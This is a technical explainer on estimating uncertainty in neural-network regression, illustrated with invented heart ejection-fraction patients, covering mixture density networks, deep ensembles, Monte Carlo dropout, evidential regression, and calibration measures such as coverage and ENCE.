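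The predicted distribution for K has a mean of 50. Its variance is 4 from the width of the components plus 100 from the distance between them, so its standard deviation is about 10.2. The true value can lie within 5 points of 50 only if it is at least 2.5 standard deviations from the centre of its own component, which has a probability of about 0.6%. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives a probability of about 38%.

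A mixture therefore has no single confidence value. Its variance is one option, but other summaries can rank patients differently. The table compares K with patient B from the first section, whose blurred video led to a single Gaussian with mean 45 and standard deviation 8.

| Measure | Patient K | Patient B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (points) | 10.2 | 8 | K |
| Entropy | 2.81 | 3.50 | B |
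| Width of the smallest region holding 90% of the probability (points) | 13.2 | 26.3 | B |
| Chance that the truth is within 5 points of the mean | 0.6% | 47% | K |
| Chance that the truth is within 5 points of a peak | 49% | 47% | B, slightly |

Entropy is the average of −ln p(y) over the predicted distribution, which is the expected negative log-likelihood if that distribution is correct. The entropy of K's predicted distribution is the same as that of a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4. Moving its peaks to 30 and 70 would leave the entropy unchanged, even though the two possibilities would be much further apart. A mixture's entropy has no simple formula, so software has to approximate it.

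The smallest 90% region consists of the most probable values, which together account for 90% of the probability. K's region has two parts, from 36.7% to 43.3% and from 56.7% to 63.3%. An interval that cuts off 5% of the probability at each end would run from 37.4% to 62.6%, and most of it would contain little probability.

If errors of up to 5 points are harmless, the most useful of these values to a hospital is the chance that the error stays within that tolerance. But someone has to choose the tolerance, and the result depends on which estimate the system reports. K's mean is almost certain to be off by more than 5 points, while one of her peaks is about as safe to report as B's mean. The two-part region would be more useful to a clinician who can order another test, because it shows that the test only has to distinguish between two narrow ranges.

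None of these values separates noise variance from model uncertainty, and El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles* that a mixture density network cannot separate them. In this example, the 100 units of variance between K's peaks are noise variance, because they come from a difference between patients that the video does not show. More training data would not remove them.

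### Collapsed and unused components

Variance collapse, described in the previous section, happens more easily in a mixture. One component can shrink onto a single training value with little loss of likelihood on the remaining cases, because the other components still cover them. A component with a weight of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.001 has a density of about 4 at its centre, twenty times the peak density of a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.

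Bishop argued that the exponential helps to avoid widths of zero, but a width can still come very close to zero, since a raw output of −7 gives a width of 0.0009. A common precaution is early stopping, which ends training when the loss on separate data starts to rise. Hjorth (1999), in *Regularisation of Mixture Density Networks*, considered this less than ideal because the weights, centres and widths are unlikely to reach their best values at the same time. He instead fixed the centres and widths in advance, so that the network learned only the weights, and penalised the complexity of that part of the model. He reported that this performed well against earlier published results on artificial data and on satellite measurements of ocean wind.

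In the opposite failure, usually called mode collapse, one wide component covers both of K's peaks and the other component's weight falls towards zero. *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (2019) connects this with the special regularisation that developers use against overfitting, so a remedy for one kind of collapse may encourage the other.

A merged component can be slow to separate. If its centre is 50 and its width is 10.2, each training step for the centre is divided by the variance, 104. The unused component has almost no responsibility for any patient, so it hardly moves. In *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026) multiply the step for each centre by the component's variance and divide it by the component's weight, which gives rᵢ(y − μᵢ)/wᵢ. A wide component then moves as readily as a narrow one, and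 a small weight alone no longer keeps a component from moving. With only one component, the method is equivalent, up to constants, to beta-NLL with β = 1.

The first experiment fitted two components to points from two well-separated clusters, without a neural network. The standard loss took more than 5,000 steps and the new method about 500. At ten times the learning rate (the size of each training step), the standard loss collapsed, putting nearly all the weight on one component. The entropy of the two weights, which is 0.693 if they are equal and zero if one component has all the weight, was 0.010 with the standard loss and 0.660 with the new method.

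In a second test, a network had to fit two sine curves that cross. Over five runs at each of three learning rates, the standard loss gave average entropies between 0.41 and 0.56, while the new method gave 0.693 every time. The standard loss's averages and standard deviations are consistent with one or two runs in five collapsing completely and the rest succeeding. Retraining from another random start might therefore fix a collapsed network. Hjorth describes an easy precaution, which is to group the training targets into clusters and start one component at the centre of each.

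The benefit on real data is less clear. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, the new method improved the negative log-likelihood from −1.67 to −1.73 on robot movements and from −3.09 to −3.29 on the energy use of buildings. On house prices it worsened from −0.67 to −0.39, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They name house prices as the only exception on likelihood, but with the KFAC training algorithm the new method was also much worse on robot movements (−0.69 against −1.64) and on energy use (−0.43 against −0.96).

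### Choosing the number of components

Bishop advised using at least as many components as the largest number of distinct answers that any input can have. Extra components should do little harm, since the network can give them tiny weights or place two of them in the same position. One of his artificial datasets had three answers for some inputs and one for others. A network with three components fitted it well by shifting nearly all the weight to a single component for inputs with one answer. Using five components gave almost identical results.

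A developer usually doesn't know the right number of components in advance. Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, tried two, three and five on each dataset and kept the number that gave the best predictions on held-out training cases.

A network with many components may not use them all. Chen and colleagues trained a ten-component network to produce images of handwritten digits. Even with their method, the entropy of the weights was 0.688, about what two equally weighted components would give. For the ejection-fraction network, an unused component matters only if another component has spread to cover two peaks. Comparing the loss on held-out patients across several random starts should reveal this.

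### Inputs far from the training data

A mixture density network is no safer for Patient C, the six-year-old, than a network that outputs a single Gaussian, because it may output two narrow components for her that are both wrong. Bishop noted that validating a prediction also depends on how common its input is, which a mixture density network does not model.

Winheim and colleagues removed part of the input range from an artificial dataset and checked whether the predicted uncertainty grew there. It grew for two methods that combine several networks, but not for LipNet, a single network that outputs several possible values. They did not test a mixture density network, but it has the same weakness in principle, because one set of trained parameters determines every output.

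El-Laham and colleagues tested mixture density networks on share prices after market conditions had changed. They trained the networks on the share price of the cruise company Royal Caribbean up to April 2020 and tested them on the following five months. The average negative log-likelihood was 18.83 for the mixture density network and 5.94 for a deep ensemble, which combines separately trained networks. The mixture density network's average is very imprecise, with a standard error of 17.82 over only five runs, and a few very poor runs may account for it. On Google's share price in a stable period, the two methods scored almost the same, at 2.46 and 2.44. Their scores differed by no more than 0.21 on any of seven standard datasets, where the test cases resembled the training data.

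### Calibration against a single Gaussian

For patients like K, a single Gaussian cannot be calibrated at every level. A Gaussian with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10.2 percentage points has a 90% interval that contains nearly all the true values, but its 50% interval, from 43% to 57%, contains only 6% of them. A mixture can give the right coverage for both intervals, but it is harder to establish whether it does so on real data.

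Chen and colleagues compared mixtures with a single-Gaussian network trained with beta-NLL. When trained with the same algorithm and the standard mixture loss, the mixtures had the better likelihood on all three datasets, by 0.07 to 0.54. But likelihood depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and they didn't measure calibration. Their accuracy figures don't show which of the two improved either, because they scored each mixture by the component centre closest to the true values, which a user couldn't identify in advance.

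In *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) measured the calibration of mixture outputs on 57 tabular datasets. For each test case, they calculated how much of the predicted probability lay below the true value. In a calibrated model, this share is below 10% for a tenth of the cases, below 20% for a fifth, and so on. After correcting for the number of tests, they rejected calibration on 11 datasets, but they also report a p-value of zero for most of the 57, which should have led to many more rejections. Mixture outputs are evidently not calibrated automatically, but it is unclear how many of the datasets are affected.

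The benchmark by Izbicki and Rodrigues, which covers 39 datasets and training sets of 50 to 20,000 cases, is more favourable. With 5,000 or more training cases, the mixture density network typically had the best calibration of all the methods. But the single-Gaussian methods were linear models or collections of decision trees, so the results don't show whether adding components to a given neural network improves its calibration. A hospital can check this by training the ejection-fraction network with one component and with several, then comparing the coverage of each version's 50% and 90% intervals on held-out patients.

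### Probabilities over bins

Another way to represent two peaks is to divide the range of possible values into bins and have the network output a probability for each. With bins 5 points wide, the two bins bordering 40% and the two bordering 60% would each receive nearly a quarter of K's probability. Dividing a bin's probability by its width gives the density. The network again uses softmax, and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the bin that contains the recorded value.

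With bins, the developer doesn't have to choose a number of peaks. The density also can't exceed one divided by the bin width, so no component can shrink onto a training value and make the likelihood infinite, though the network can still put far too much probability in one bin. A drawback is that the loss treats all wrong bins alike. If the recorded value is 41%, probability placed just below 40% reduces the loss no more than probability placed at 80%.

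In Izbicki and Rodrigues's benchmark, a network with 30, 50 or 100 bins tied with the mixture density network in average rank on the main score for the predicted density when trained on 20,000 cases. Bins did especially well when the target took only a few distinct values, or nearly so. They could therefore suit a hospital that records ejection fraction only in steps of 5 points.

Some recent models, called tabular foundation models, are trained in advance on many artificial datasets and can predict distributions without training on the user's data. The user supplies a table of labelled cases together with the new case. TabPFN-2.5 returns probabilities over bins, and TabICL returns quantiles, the values below which given shares of the outcomes should fall.

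On the main density score, one of these models came first on 32 of the 39 datasets with 50 labelled cases and on 36 with 1,000. The two versions of TabPFN had average calibration ranks of 4.4 to 4.6 with 50 cases, among the best of some twenty methods, but these worsened to between 7 and 9 from 5,000 cases upwards. Izbicki and Rodrigues suggest that recalibration could help. TabPFN's calibration was still competitive with the best alternatives when they used 50,000 galaxies to predict redshift, a measure related to distance.

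A hospital with 50 labelled patients might find such a model attractive, but it would first have to turn each video into a row of measurements. If those measurements were hundreds of internal features from a video network, larger datasets could require too much memory. Both versions of TabPFN ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte graphics card when given a table with 384 columns and 20,000 training cases.

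## Deep ensembles and what their spread measures

For patient C, the six-year-old, a single network gives an estimate of 51% or 62%, depending on its random initialization. A hospital that runs only one network sees one of these estimates and can't tell that the other was just as possible. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately and combines their predictions, so the hospital can see the difference.

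Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Choose the number of members, M. The default is five.
2. Give every member the same architecture, with two outputs for the estimate and the variance, but different random initial parameters.
3. Train each member separately on all the training data, in its own random order, using the negative log-likelihood.
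4. For a new input, average the members' predicted distributions with equal weights.
5. Replace this mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on a random resample of the training data, which is called bagging. A resample of the same size, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct cases. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse, and that random initial weights and random ordering of the training data gave enough variety.

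"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" also describes adversarial training as an optional step. Each update copies the training example and shifts every input value by 1% of that input's range, in whichever direction increases the loss. The network then trains on both versions with the same target, which should make its predictions vary smoothly around the training data. Adversarial training made little difference to the regression results, and on a naval propulsion dataset it worsened a single network's negative log-likelihood from −5.65 to −4.08.

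### Where the total variance comes from

The previous section's formula for the variance of a mixture applies here, with every weight equal to 1/M. If μ* is the average of the members' estimates, it gives

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)²

The first term is the average of the members' variances and serves as the estimate of noise variance. The second is the ensemble spread, the variance of the members' estimates, which researchers usually interpret as model uncertainty. For an invented patient L, five members give these outputs:

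| Member | Estimate (%) | σ (points) | σ² | Squared distance from 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 55 | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| 3 | 50 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 4 | 57 | 6 | 36 | 16 |
| 5 | 51 | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| Average | 53 | | 23.6 | 6.8 |

L's total variance is 23.6 + 6.8 = 30.4, so her standard deviation is 5.5 points and her 90% interval runs from about 44% to 62%.

A single Gaussian suits L because her five estimates lie close together compared with their widths, but it suits C less well. If both of C's networks output a σ of 3, the mixture has peaks near 51% and 62%, while the Gaussian peaks between them at 56.5%. Patient K's two peaks in the previous section described two groups of patients, whereas C's come from two random starts and would probably move if the hospital trained the networks again.

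Five members also give only a rough measurement of the spread. If the estimates of all possible members followed a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for their variance, based on L's five, would run from about 3 to 70. A second ensemble trained on the same videos could therefore rank patients noticeably differently. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues, 2026) divides by M − 1 instead of M, the usual correction for a small sample. That raises L's spread to 8.5 but makes it no more precise.

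### The first regression results

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of five networks on ten tabular datasets. They split most of the datasets into training and test cases in 20 different ways, and gave each network one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest datasets. They compared the ensembles with two approximate Bayesian methods, using figures from earlier papers. Probabilistic backpropagation keeps a probability distribution over every parameter, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off.

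The deep ensemble had the best average negative log-likelihood on eight of the ten datasets, and dropout was ahead by 0.02 or less on the other two. Several of the ensemble's leads were also small compared with the variation between splits. However, dropout had the smaller typical error on eight datasets. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attributed this to training the ensemble on likelihood instead of squared error, an effect that later researchers disputed.

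They also tried a single mean-variance network and a "plain" ensemble, whose five members output only an estimate and train on squared error. The spread of those five estimates is the plain ensemble's whole predicted variance. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on seven of the datasets, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Monte Carlo dropout | One mean-variance network | Deep ensemble of five | Plain ensemble of five |
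|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.41 | 17.28 |
| Concrete strength | 3.04 | 3.22 | 3.06 | 16.07 |
| Energy use of buildings | 1.99 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 9.54 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | −0.95 | −1.11 | −1.20 | 2.12 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.80 | −5.65 | −5.63 | −5.68 |
| Power plant output | 2.80 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 35.78 |
| Protein structure | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.83 | 40.98 |

A single mean-variance network already achieved much of the ensemble's advantage over dropout. It achieved all of it on the naval data and more than half on energy use. Going from one network to five improved the likelihood on six of these seven datasets, usually by 0.03 to 0.23, but hardly changed the accuracy of the estimates.

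### Ensembles without a variance output

The plain ensemble did far worse than a single mean-variance network on six of the seven datasets. The exception was the naval data, probably because those targets contain very little noise. Doubling the ensemble to ten members helped, but its score on Boston house prices was still poor, at 10.61.

A plain ensemble understates uncertainty because its variance has no noise term. For patient L, it would report a variance of 6.8 and a 90% interval of about 49% to 57%, leaving out the variance of 23.6 that comes from scatter in the recorded values. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues predicted the release years of songs this way, intervals meant to hold 80% of the true values held only 20%. If the errors followed a bell curve, the intervals would have had to be about five times as wide. Widening every interval by the same factor could correct the average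 width, but it could not distinguish patient A's sharp video from patient B's blurred one if the ensemble's spread were the same for both.

The name "deep ensemble" covers both kinds. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), for example, describes a deep ensemble as a set of models that differ only in their initialisation and whose separate predictions are used to infer the predictive distribution, but it doesn't mention a variance output. The looser usage does no harm in classification, where every member already outputs probabilities. In regression, if "deep ensembles" gave intervals that were much too narrow, the first thing to check is whether the members predicted a variance.

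A proper deep ensemble can behave like a plain one if every member has fitted its training data exactly and its predicted variance has collapsed. The first term is then close to zero, and only the spread is left.

### Errors that all members share

For any true value y, the spread obeys an exact identity:

average squared error of the members = squared error of the ensemble + spread

Suppose L's true ejection fraction is 47%. The ensemble members' errors are then 5, 8, 3, 10 and 4 points, and their average squared error is 42.8. The ensemble's estimate of 53% is off by 6 points, so its squared error is 36. The difference, 6.8, is the spread of the members' predictions for L. If the true value were 33%, the members' average squared error would be 406.8 and the ensemble's would be 400, and the difference would again be 6.8. The spread is the amount by which averaging the predictions reduces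 squared error relative to the members' average, and it does not depend on how large the remaining error is.

The argument for using an ensemble's spread as a warning is indirect. A network's loss has many good minima, and *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes how the random start and the order of the data lead each member to a different one. The members' predictions all have to be close to the recorded values where training data are dense, but they can differ where data are sparse, so large disagreement should indicate an unfamiliar input.

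The argument fails when something causes all the members to make the same mistake. Suppose the clinicians who traced the training videos consistently drew the contracted chamber too large. Every member would learn to underestimate ejection fraction, and their predictions would agree. The same happens if the shared architecture shrinks each video until a relevant detail disappears. In the first section's example, networks trained only on adults all overestimated by 10 points for children. If each member also has an error of its own with a standard deviation of 2, the expected squared error is 104 for one member and 100.8 for an ensemble of five. The expected spread is 3.2. Adding more members brings the ensemble's expected squared error closer to 100, but never below it.

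Members also share one sample of patients. Kompa and colleagues, in the heart-disease example from the first section, measured how far risk estimates moved when the sample changed. A deep ensemble never changes the sample. The full variance of a trained network's estimate has two parts:

full variance = average spread within one training set + variance of the ensemble's mean between training sets

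The spread includes only the first part. An ensemble whose members barely depend on their random starts could have almost no spread, even if its estimates would have been quite different had the hospital recruited different patients.

In *NOMU*, Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2022) looked for failures of this kind in regression problems with few data points and almost no noise, where nearly all the uncertainty should be model uncertainty. The ensembles' bounds were sometimes unreasonably narrow far from the data and sometimes unreasonably wide at the training points themselves. These examples support the paper's argument for its own competing method, but they do show that the indirect argument can fail even in simple problems.

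### Whether one larger network would do as well

A more basic challenge concerns networks with more parameters than training cases, which can fit those cases exactly. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied a simplified version, the random feature model. It has one layer of D randomly chosen hidden units, and training adjusts only the weights on their outputs. If D is larger than the number of training cases N, many settings of the weights fit perfectly, and training selects the one with the smallest norm.

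Under mild conditions, averaging infinitely many such models provably gives exactly the same prediction as one model with infinitely many hidden units. The spread is therefore the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide model. It measures how much the estimate would change if the network were larger, rather than uncertainty due to limited data.

In a special case the two are related. If the hidden units' outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the spread at input x is

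spread(x) = r²(x) × S / (D − N − 1)

Here S is a constant that measures the size of the infinitely wide solution, and r²(x) is the variance that a Gaussian process would report. A Gaussian process is a standard Bayesian regression method whose variance grows with distance from the training data. The spread ranks inputs in the same order as the Gaussian process, but its scale depends on the width of the network. With six training cases, going from 200 hidden units to 400 changes the divisor from 193 to 393, which roughly halves the spread without any new data.

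When the hidden units are not Gaussian, as in real networks, the ranking can differ too. Dern and colleagues compared the two variances for models with six training points and 200 hidden units of a common type, and the curves had clearly different shapes. They also trained ordinary three-layer networks on 12,000 Californian house prices, and ensembles made about the same errors as single larger networks with the same total number of parameters.

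Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) had reached a similar view in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, based on experiments on image classification. They compared an ensemble of four standard networks with a single wider network that was equally accurate. Both improved on one standard network for mostly the same images, with a correlation of 0.81. They also found that ensemble members disagreed more on images from an unfamiliar source. But among images on which the members' own average uncertainty was equal, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar images, so it seemed to add little to the individual members' uncertainty estimates.

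This may carry over only partly to ejection fraction. A classifier's probabilities determine both its answer and its confidence, so the two may well change together. A mean-variance network has a separate output for σ, so C's σ could stay small while her estimates move 11 points apart. Dern and colleagues studied regression, but in models with no variance output and untrained hidden units. They acknowledge that such models cannot fully explain real networks. Neither group tested whether a single larger mean-variance network gives as useful a total variance as an ensemble of smaller ones.

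Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, since a single model of equal quality is not always easy to train. Gillis and Trappenberg also still treat deep ensembles as the gold standard, though their survey focuses on classification. For a hospital, the theory is mainly a reason not to treat the spread as a measure of how much data is missing. An estimate that changes with the random initialization is still less trustworthy, and that alone may be enough for the spread to identify poor predictions. The hospital can test this on held-out patients.

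### The cost of five networks and the dropout alternative

An ensemble of five needs five times the training, storage and computation of one network. The first few members bring most of the benefit. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues classified photographs from ImageNet, the negative log-likelihood fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten. Five passes over one ultrasound video are probably practical for a hospital. But the atomic simulations that Schäfer and colleagues work on call the network at every step, so a fivefold slowdown would mean simulations a fifth as long in the same computing time.

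Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, avoids training several networks. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each update. Normally the network uses all its units once training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching random units off. It runs the same input through the network several times and takes the variance of the outputs as the spread. As *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out, this requires only one set of parameters, although each patient's prediction still takes several passes.

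Its authors justified it as an approximation to averaging over all plausible parameter settings. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that any such approximation has to depend on the training data, whereas developers often fix the dropout rate in advance. Suppose the last layer adds up 100 contributions of 0.5 points each to reach an estimate of 50%. Dropout removes each one with probability p and scales up the rest to keep the average at 50. The variance across passes is

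100 × 0.5² × p / (1 − p)

The standard deviation is 1.7 points at a dropout rate of 10% and 5 points at 50%. Adding ten thousand videos would not change this spread if the contributions stayed the same. Similarly, Heiss and colleagues found in their tests that dropout's bounds were roughly even in width and did not narrow at the training points.

Dropout, like a plain ensemble, lacks a noise term unless the network has a variance output. Heiss and colleagues credit Kendall and Gal with combining dropout and a variance output in 2017.

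### Several last layers on one network

The members of a shallow ensemble share every layer except the last, so their final layers all take the same features as input. Schäfer and colleagues estimate that training and running one takes about as much computation as a single network when the target is a plain number. Forces are derivatives of the predicted energy, so the software has to differentiate each member separately, and the computation again grows with the number of members. Predicting ejection fraction doesn't require these derivatives, so it avoids the extra computation.

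Something in training must make the members differ. With fixed features and plenty of data, a single setting of a linear last layer minimizes squared error, so members trained on squared error would tend to become identical. Schäfer and colleagues instead train all the members together on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, using the variance of their estimates as σ². If the ensemble's mean is off by 8 points, the loss falls when the members' estimates move further apart.

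Training this kind of shallow ensemble fits the members' disagreement to the total error, including the noise, so their spread does not measure model uncertainty alone. In a deep ensemble, by contrast, no part of the loss rewards disagreement, and the members' variance outputs account for the noise. The shallow ensemble's spread can still be a good confidence value. Schäfer and colleagues report better calibration than from ensembles that relied only on random initialization, on materials that included water, an ionic liquid and a small peptide.

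The shared layers also add a new source of error common to all members. If they turn C's small heart into features that look like an adult's, all the last layers receive the same misleading input. Gillis and Trappenberg find that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from methods whose members differ throughout the network.

### Evidential regression

The cheapest substitute needs one network and one pass. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, have the network output a distribution over possible Gaussians. It has four outputs: the estimate γ and three further numbers, ν, α and β. From these they compute

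noise variance = β / (α − 1)

model uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1))

ν can be read as the number of imaginary observations that support the estimate, so a larger ν means less model uncertainty. Outputs of γ = 53, ν = 3.47, α = 3 and β = 47.2 would reproduce patient L's values of 23.6 and 6.8.

The loss has two parts. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded value under a Student's t distribution, which results from averaging over all the possible Gaussians. The second is a penalty, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), meant to reduce the claimed evidence wherever the estimate is wrong. The developer chooses λ.

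Evidential regression had the best average negative log-likelihood on seven of nine datasets from the deep ensemble experiments, and the ensemble was ahead by 0.02 or less on the other two. Evidential regression took about 1 millisecond per prediction, while five ensemble members running in parallel took 3 to 4. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) mentions a successful application of evidential regression in which the uncertainty values guided a search for antibiotics.

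Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that the data cannot determine how the total divides into noise and model uncertainty. The likelihood contains ν and β only in the combination β(1 + ν)/ν. Any change to ν that β compensates for leaves the likelihood as it was. For patient L, with α and γ unchanged:

| ν | β | Noise variance | Model uncertainty | Total |
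|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 47.2 | 23.6 | 6.8 | 30.4 |
| 1 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 27.6 | 30.4 |

All three rows fit her recorded value equally well, so their losses differ only in the penalty. Unless the estimate is perfect, a smaller ν gives a smaller penalty. Whatever the data, the loss is therefore lowest at ν = 0, where all the variance is labelled as model uncertainty.

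Real networks give sensible-looking results because training stops before they get there. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from a cubic curve with noise of standard deviation 3. Model uncertainty was high outside the range of the training data, as Amini and colleagues had found. But how far ν fell at each point depended largely on the size of the errors early in training, so the supposed model uncertainty mostly reflected how quickly the network had learned that part of the curve. The noise output peaked at about 0.7 instead of 3, though the width of the full t distribution was about right.

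Meinert and colleagues conclude that the method is a heuristic, and that only relative differences in its model uncertainty are informative. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites their result and says the method's success is probably an artefact of optimisation. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) identifies a separate fault, which is that the derivatives fall to zero where the predicted uncertainty is very high. The network then stops learning from those cases, much as patient H's case dropped out of training. The paper adds a term to the loss to prevent this.

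The benchmark scores are compatible with this criticism because they depend on the total variance, which the data constrain. A hospital could reasonably test whether the total variance works as a confidence value. A fixed threshold on the model's part of the variance would be much less safe, because longer training can raise that part for the same patient even if the data stay the same.

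## How to measure whether confidence tracks error

A hospital can test confidence values from any method on held-out patients whose ejection fractions it knows. For each patient, the method gives an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, and the hospital has a recorded value y. A single patient provides very little evidence, because an error of 1 point is unremarkable whether σ is 1 or 8. Every measure therefore pools many patients, and what this pooling can hide depends on the measure.

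### Coverage

The simplest measure is coverage:

coverage = patients with y inside the interval / all patients

Suppose the outcomes of 170 out of 200 patients fall inside their 90% intervals, so coverage is 85%. If the true coverage were 90%, chance would typically move the result by √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 percentage points, so a shortfall of 5 points is probably real. With only 40 patients, chance would typically move the result by 4.7 points, so the same shortfall would be weak evidence.

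A network can always raise its coverage by widening its intervals. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, describe a score that also takes width into account, the coverage width-based criterion:

CWC = (average width / range of y) × (1 + penalty)

The penalty is zero if coverage reaches the target p. Otherwise it is exp(η(p − coverage)), where the developer chooses η. With a target of 90%, an average width of 20 points, a range of 60 and η set to 50, the score is 0.33 at 90% coverage and 4.4 at 85%. The penalty starts abruptly, so the score more than doubles if coverage drops from 180 of the 200 patients to 179.

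Good coverage at one level doesn't guarantee it at others, as the single wide Gaussian for patients like K showed. A calibration curve therefore compares stated and observed shares at many levels. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, summarise the curve in one number:

calibration error = Σⱼ wⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²

Here pⱼ is a chosen probability level, and p̂ⱼ is the share of patients whose recorded value lies below their predicted pⱼ quantile. The developer chooses the weights wⱼ. Because the gaps between pⱼ and p̂ⱼ are squared, a 5-percentage-point gap at one level adds only 0.0025 when the weight is 1.

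Even a perfect calibration curve doesn't show that σ is informative, because Levi and colleagues' predictor, described in the first section, has such a curve although its spread is random.

### Standardised errors

Dividing each error by its σ gives the standardised error z = (y − μ)/σ. If σ is right, the average of z² is 1. For patients D to G in the first section, version 1 of the network has an average z² of 1. Version 2 has an average of 4, because every error is twice the stated σ.

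A similar test compares the average variance with the average squared error, but the result doesn't depend on which σ belongs to which patient. Suppose a network swaps the values for patients A and B, giving 8 to the sharp video and 3 to the blurred one. The average variance and the expected squared error are both still 36.5, but the average z² rises to about 3.6, mostly because of B. In *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, Pernot (2023) randomly shuffled the correct σ values of 5,000 artificial cases. The ratio of error variance to average stated variance was 0.98, close to the ideal value of 1, but the variance of z was 53.8.

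Both tests use averages of squares, so a few extreme cases can dominate the results. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, applied them to nine datasets of chemical and material properties, whose σ values the original researchers had already corrected. The tests gave conflicting results on five of the nine, and consistent results on only 14 of a further 33 datasets. Many of these datasets had heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors or σ values were much more common than in a bell curve.

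Heavy tails also make it hard to estimate how far an average could have moved by chance. The usual method is the bootstrap, which resamples the test cases many times and recalculates the average each time. A 95% bootstrap interval should accept a perfectly calibrated model 95% of the time, but in simulations with 5,000 cases and the heaviest-tailed errors, it did so only about 65% of the time, even with z².

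Coverage is less vulnerable to extreme errors, since a patient just outside the interval counts the same as one 30 points outside. The rule that about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean also holds for distributions with fairly heavy tails. The share is 95.4% for a bell curve and 95.3% for a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which produces many more extreme values. *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2024) found that coverage made it possible to test 20% more datasets than the average of z² did. The drawback is that coverage doesn't measure how large the misses are.

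### Groups of patients with similar σ

An average z² of 1 can result from some σ values being too large and others too small. Levi and colleagues' remedy was to check calibration separately among confident and unconfident predictions. Their expected normalised calibration error, or ENCE, sorts the patients by σ and divides them into B groups of equal size. For each group it compares the root mean squared error (RMSE) with the root mean variance (RMV), which is the square root of the average σ²:

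ENCE = (1/B) Σ |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

Suppose three groups of 100 patients have stated standard deviations of 3, 5 and 8 points and actual RMSEs of 3.3, 5 and 10. The relative gaps are 10%, 0% and 25%, so the ENCE is 11.7%. The measure detects shuffled or random σ values but not a constant one, so version 1 of the network, with a σ of 7 for everyone, would pass.

A perfect network doesn't score zero either. In a group of k patients with Gaussian errors, chance moves the RMSE by a relative standard deviation of about 1/√(2k). The average absolute size of a Gaussian deviation is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives 1/√(πk). With M patients in B groups, k is M/B, so

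ENCE of a perfect network ≈ √(B/(πM))

Simulations in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) show the same growth with the square root of the number of groups. With 5,000 cases in 36 groups, a perfectly calibrated model scored about 5%, close to the 4.8% the formula gives. For 200 patients in ten groups, the formula gives 13%, which a hospital could easily mistake for poor calibration.

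Pernot calculates ENCE for several numbers of groups (B), plots it against √B and extends the line back to zero. If the model is calibrated, the confidence interval for the intercept should include zero. One research group reported an ENCE of about 5% for 13,885 molecules in 15 groups, and Pernot's intercept was about 2%. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) recommends keeping at least 30 cases in each group and leaving out results from very few groups, typically fewer than 16 to 36. The test therefore needs at least about 500 patients, and more to fit the line well.

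Using too few groups can hide a fault. Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, found a cluster of predictions with a σ of about 0.01 and errors below 0.00000001, which suggests something odd in the data. The cluster was not visible with the 15 groups used in the original study, or with 20, but it appeared with 30.

Published ENCE values may come from different formulas. Tolloso and colleagues compare variances instead of standard deviations. If errors are 10% larger than the model predicts, their formula gives 21% instead of the usual 10%.

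### Scores for the whole distribution

The negative log-likelihood, which most of the networks described so far minimise in training, can also serve as a test score. Leaving out the constant, the Gaussian version is

L = ½ (z² + ln σ²)

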